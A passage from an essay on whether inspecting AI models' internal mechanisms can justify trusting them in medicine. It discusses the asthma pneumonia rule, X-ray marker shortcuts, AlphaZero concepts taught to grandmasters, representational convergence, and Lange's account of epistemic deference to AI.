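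The objection is therefore strongest against the assurance a hospital would most like from inspection, that a model has no hidden shortcut. That assurance depends on a track record, which so far is short, consists mostly of flaws that researchers planted, and seldom includes sound models. The record could improve, because some flaws that nobody planted will come to light only after a model has passed an inspection. If developers and hospitals kept the inspection reports, they could count how many of these flaws the inspectors had caught.

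## Whether inspection depends on similarity to human reasoning

Suppose the inspectors do have an excellent record, and they correctly report that temperature and breathing raised the sepsis score. The doctor finds this reassuring because she would have looked at temperature and breathing herself. If they had traced the score to the spacing of certain heartbeats, the account would have been just as accurate but would not have reassured her. This suggests a second objection, that people accept a mechanism when they recognise it as good reasoning, and the reasoning they recognise is their own. Trust based on inspection would then rest on the model's resemblance to them, as in the argument from self-trust.

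Inspection would still be useful to someone who trusts a model only when it reasons like a human, since it could reveal a similarity that she can't see from the outside. But this trust wouldn't extend to methods that humans don't use, and people most want help from models whose methods are better than human ones.

The tools may add to the problem, because researchers label features in words, and people have words mainly for what they already know. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* that any description of a new concept in ordinary language will resemble existing concepts. Researchers may also leave a feature out of the diagram if nobody can name it. People inspecting the model could therefore judge its reasoning by how familiar it looks rather than by whether it is sound.

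### Asthma, urea and X-ray markers

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one dataset, 86% of the time they ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, compared with 77% for a standard statistical method. But a less accurate system, whose rules people could read, learned the rule that a history of asthma *lowers* a patient's risk of dying.

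The team asked the doctors about this, as Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, and they said the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics notice breathing trouble early and come in sooner, and hospitals treat them aggressively, often in intensive care, so fewer of them die. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would withdraw the care that had kept these patients alive.

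The team knew several ways to repair the networks' predictions for asthmatics, but gave up on the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. For example, pregnant women might also have got better care than average, and the networks might have learned to predict low risk for them.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data, which covered 14,199 patients, with a model that people can read directly. It adds up separate scores:

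log odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + scores for ten pairs of items.

Each score can be drawn as a graph. According to Caruana, the model was as accurate as the best of the old networks. It had learned the asthma rule too, and it had learned to treat chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering the risk, probably for the same reason. Nobody had noticed the last two patterns in the 1990s.

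People questioned the asthma rule because it was strange, but the doctors needed to know how hospitals had treated the patients to answer the question. Caruana adds that the rule would be fine for an insurer predicting how many patients will die under the usual care. The rule is equally unlike a doctor's reasoning in both uses, so resemblance to that reasoning can't explain why it is acceptable for the insurer but dangerous for deciding whom to admit to hospital.

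Knowing what is wrong with a rule is not always enough to fix it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes how researchers and a physician removed the effect of asthma from the model, so that it gave asthmatics an average risk. But Caruana and colleagues say that asthmatics who stay out of hospital are at much higher risk than other patients. Hospitals using the edited model might therefore still send too many asthmatics home. The records can't tell us much about how many, since most asthmatics in them went straight to intensive care.

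The chest X-ray networks in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) had a cruder fault. The researchers trained them in the same way as several published systems, on 408 images of patients with COVID-19 from journal articles and websites, and 112,120 images of patients without it from a single American hospital. The networks did very well on other images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

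Maps of the influential parts of each image sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image's edges and the markers that label the left or right side of the body. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped markers between positive and negative images, the predictions shifted with the markers, significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. They conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease.

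A radiologist can reject the networks' use of the markers because she knows that the markers come from the X-ray department and have nothing to do with the virus. She doesn't need to know how closely the networks resemble her. A medical student who had to learn to recognize the disease from the same two sets of images might well start using the markers too.

Her knowledge also helps with shortcuts that a test on a second hospital's images would miss. DeGrave and colleagues found that some possible shortcuts, such as the patient's position, carried over from one set of images to the other, so a network could rely on them and still pass an outside test. Other shortcuts are harder to see. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, showed that a network can exploit an image's contrast and sharpness, which depend on the machine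 and its settings. Nothing in the image looks out of place, so inspectors have to know about the machines and think to check for this.

Both cases count against the claim that inspection depends entirely on recognition. Neither involved tracing a circuit, but the same reasoning would apply if one had. The objection is right, however, about where people look. The pneumonia model gave a low risk to patients whose blood urea was recorded as zero. The zero often meant that nobody had ordered the test, probably because the patient looked well, so the score partly reflected a doctor's opinion, as it did in the sepsis model that relied on culture orders. A reader could mistake the low risk score for sound physiology, because low urea is healthy. Caruana and colleagues caught the problem because they knew how the hospital coded missing tests.

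### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

If people who inspected a model only ever trusted familiar reasoning, they could never come to accept a method that no human uses. Chess is a good test case. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) found that they could still predict many human chess concepts from its activations.

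Schut and colleagues looked for the rest. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so they compared its activations along the continuation it preferred with those along an inferior one. They searched for a direction, with as few non-zero numbers as possible, along which the preferred continuation scored at least as high as the inferior one at every step. They treated each such direction as a candidate concept and used no human labels in the search.

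Most candidates were useless or already known, so the researchers filtered them twice:

- *Teachability.* They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move less than 20% of the time in positions typical of the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- *Novelty.* They kept a concept only if they could rebuild it more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1% of those left.

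Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the remaining concepts without being told what they were. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
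| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems right given that only four grandmasters took part. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned to look for odd moves. The researchers compared their teaching of the earlier version of AlphaZero with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters. A puzzle also counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure how well the grandmasters had learned to play like AlphaZero, and the main evidence that this is a good way to play is that AlphaZero wins.

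But a grandmaster can also check a single idea at the board. In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop, lets a pawn drive it off, and then retreats to the same square. The detour prepares a queen sacrifice a few moves later, though it looks like a waste of time at first. Because Black's pawn has moved, Black's king is exposed and White stands better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster called the idea behind these puzzles useful but "not natural".

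He could therefore see that the plan worked without recognising it as his own kind of reasoning. He did need to understand its parts, such as exposed kings and weak pawns, and he could not have learned the plan from a list of activations. Inspection therefore depends on some similarity to human reasoning, but less than the objection requires. Similarly, someone has to know German to follow a proof written in German, but knowing German isn't her reason for believing the theorem. Haiku's way of adding is also odd, but anyone can check with a pencil that it works. If an explanation is too long for any human to read, people can't check it themselves and have to trust whatever procedure produced it.

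Learning whether a judgment was right takes longer in medicine than in chess. But if inspectors traced a sepsis score to an unfamiliar pattern of heartbeats, the hospital could search its old recordings for the pattern and see how often a positive culture followed. That would test whether the pattern predicts infection, separately from the model's past diagnoses, and doctors might learn to use it.

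### Whether models and brains arrive at the same features

The objection would matter less if capable systems all developed much the same features, because human labels would then usually fit. Huh and colleagues proposed something close to this for AI models in 2024. Their *Platonic representation hypothesis* says that as models become more capable, they converge on a common representation of the world, even if they differ in design and training data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming and extends the claim to the human brain, but notes that nobody agrees on what the models are converging to.

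To measure convergence, researchers give two models the same items and compare how each arranges them internally. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common measures favour large models even when there is nothing to find. Suppose two unrelated models describe n items with d₁ and d₂ numbers each, all on the same scale. The total squared association between their descriptions will on average be

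d₁ × d₂ / (n − 1),

and not zero, so wide models tested on few items seem to agree. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deep models have more pairs to choose from.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items to see what scores chance would produce. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared. The models still tended to agree on which items were closest to which, though not on how close they were. Chance explains little of that agreement. If each item has 10 nearest neighbours in a set of 1,001 items, two unrelated models will share about 1% of those neighbours on average.

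Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that applying the correction to the best match over layers can itself remove the trend, so they regard convergence of the overall arrangement as an open question. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives predictions from the hypothesis, for instance that larger models should match brain recordings better. But Gröger and colleagues cite work showing that the choice of measure can change which models look most like a brain.

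There is decent evidence that models agree on which things are similar. If a medical model groups pauses in breathing with a slow pulse, as other models and doctors do, a label for the group such as "breathing trouble" is more likely to be right. But two models can group symptoms the same way and still use them differently.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They divided each model at the first layer whose activations indicated whether its answer would be correct. The models' average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

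The 0.875 is weak evidence of shared learning, since their measure is one of those that Gröger and colleagues criticise. In a separate comparison, networks with random weights scored higher than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612). The drop is harder to dismiss, because the models and problems were the same at both stages. Some of it may only reflect differences in how the models prepare their output, as they divide text into different tokens. But the drop fits a result from chess, which suggests that models may be least like humans where they outperform them. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a model of grandmaster strength and found that its early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, compared with 50–65% in the deeper layers. They credit the deeper layers with the model's superior play.

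Similarity between models also did not reliably indicate that they were right. Usama and Chang's models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), although mathematics showed the opposite pattern. Models that learn from the same flawed data can also share its flaws. If ten laboratories had trained networks on DeGrave and colleagues' two sets of X-rays, all ten networks might have learned to use the markers. Their agreement, like that of the guru's followers, would then have added no evidence that they were right.

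Convergence would therefore help inspectors label what they find in a model, and perhaps let them apply what they had learned from one model to another. It would not justify concluding that a model is as reliable as doctors because it represents illness as they do. For that conclusion, Fricker's bridging principle requires the model to match doctors in whatever makes them reliable, which includes how they use symptoms after noticing them.

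### Following part of a better reasoner's method

The doctor will often be in a worse position than the grandmasters. She can follow only part of the model's method, but the model is right more often than she is. Should she set her own opinion aside?

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers the view that she should. *AI preemptionism*, which he adapts from Zagzebski and others who defend it for human authorities, holds that the judgment of a recognised AI authority should *replace* the user's own reasons. The argument for it is about accuracy. Suppose the model is right about 90% of babies and the doctor about 70%, and their errors are independent. Among 100 babies, they can expect:

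| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 63 | 27 |
| Model wrong | 7 | 3 |

The doctor and the model disagree about 34 babies, and the model is right about 27 of them. If the doctor always follows her own view, she is right 70% of the time overall. If she follows the model in a random half of the disagreements, she is right about 80% of the time. She reaches 90% only if she follows the model every time they disagree.

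Lange rejects preemptionism for three reasons. First, an authority may not have considered everything the user knows, and people are tempted to assume that a successful model has. Second, people can become attached to a bad authority, and software gives few of the signs, such as hesitation, that would make them doubt a person. Third, a doctor who defers to an unexplained output gives up her own reasons and gets none in return.

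He proposes a *total evidence view*, on which the model's output is one reason among others, though often a weighty one. In the table, when the doctor and the model agree, the diagnosis is right for 63 of 66 babies, or 95%. When they disagree, the model is right 79% of the time. The doctor should follow the model in both cases, but with less confidence when they disagree, whereas a strict preemptionist would be 90% sure each time. This difference in confidence could decide whether she asks for another test.

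Lange's practical rule is closer to preemptionism than its name suggests. The user defers to the model unless one of four conditions holds:

1. The question lies outside the domain for which someone has validated the model.
2. There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
4. She has reasons of her own that the model plausibly did not consider.

If none of these holds, her opinion doesn't affect the verdict. The example suggests this is sensible, as long as she keeps track of how confident she should be.

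Inspection helps most with the fourth condition, and a partial account may be enough. Suppose the probability that a baby like this one has sepsis is 10%, and the model's alert raises it to 50%. The doctor has noticed a sign that is three times as likely in infected babies as in others. If the sign is grey skin, and the model has no information about skin color and used only evidence independent of it, the odds go from 1:1 to 3:1 and she should be 75% sure. If the sign is the falling temperature and the model has already given it full weight, she should stay at 50%, because going to 75% would count the same evidence twice.

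For the skin, she only needs a list of the model's inputs. The temperature is harder to check, because a model may receive a reading without using it. She needs to know what the score depended on, and she can learn that from a circuit even if she doesn't understand its other branches.

The doctor should be cautious about rejecting branches just because she can't follow them. A grandmaster who dismissed the queen sacrifice because he would never play it would have been wrong, and a doctor who marks a better diagnostician down for every unfamiliar step will make the same mistake. But if she finds a step she knows to be bad, such as one that makes the score depend on which type of thermometer the nurse used, she should reject the score even if it has a long record of success on other wards. For steps between these extremes, she can at least ask the question that the doctors answered about asthma,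 which is why the sign went with good or bad outcomes in the records and whether it will still do so here.

She can ask that only if she keeps practising medicine. Lange warns that experts who always defer may lose the skill to check what they defer to. If the doctors in the pneumonia project had no longer known how their hospitals treated asthmatics, they could have read the rule just as easily, but nobody in the meeting could have explained what was wrong with using it.
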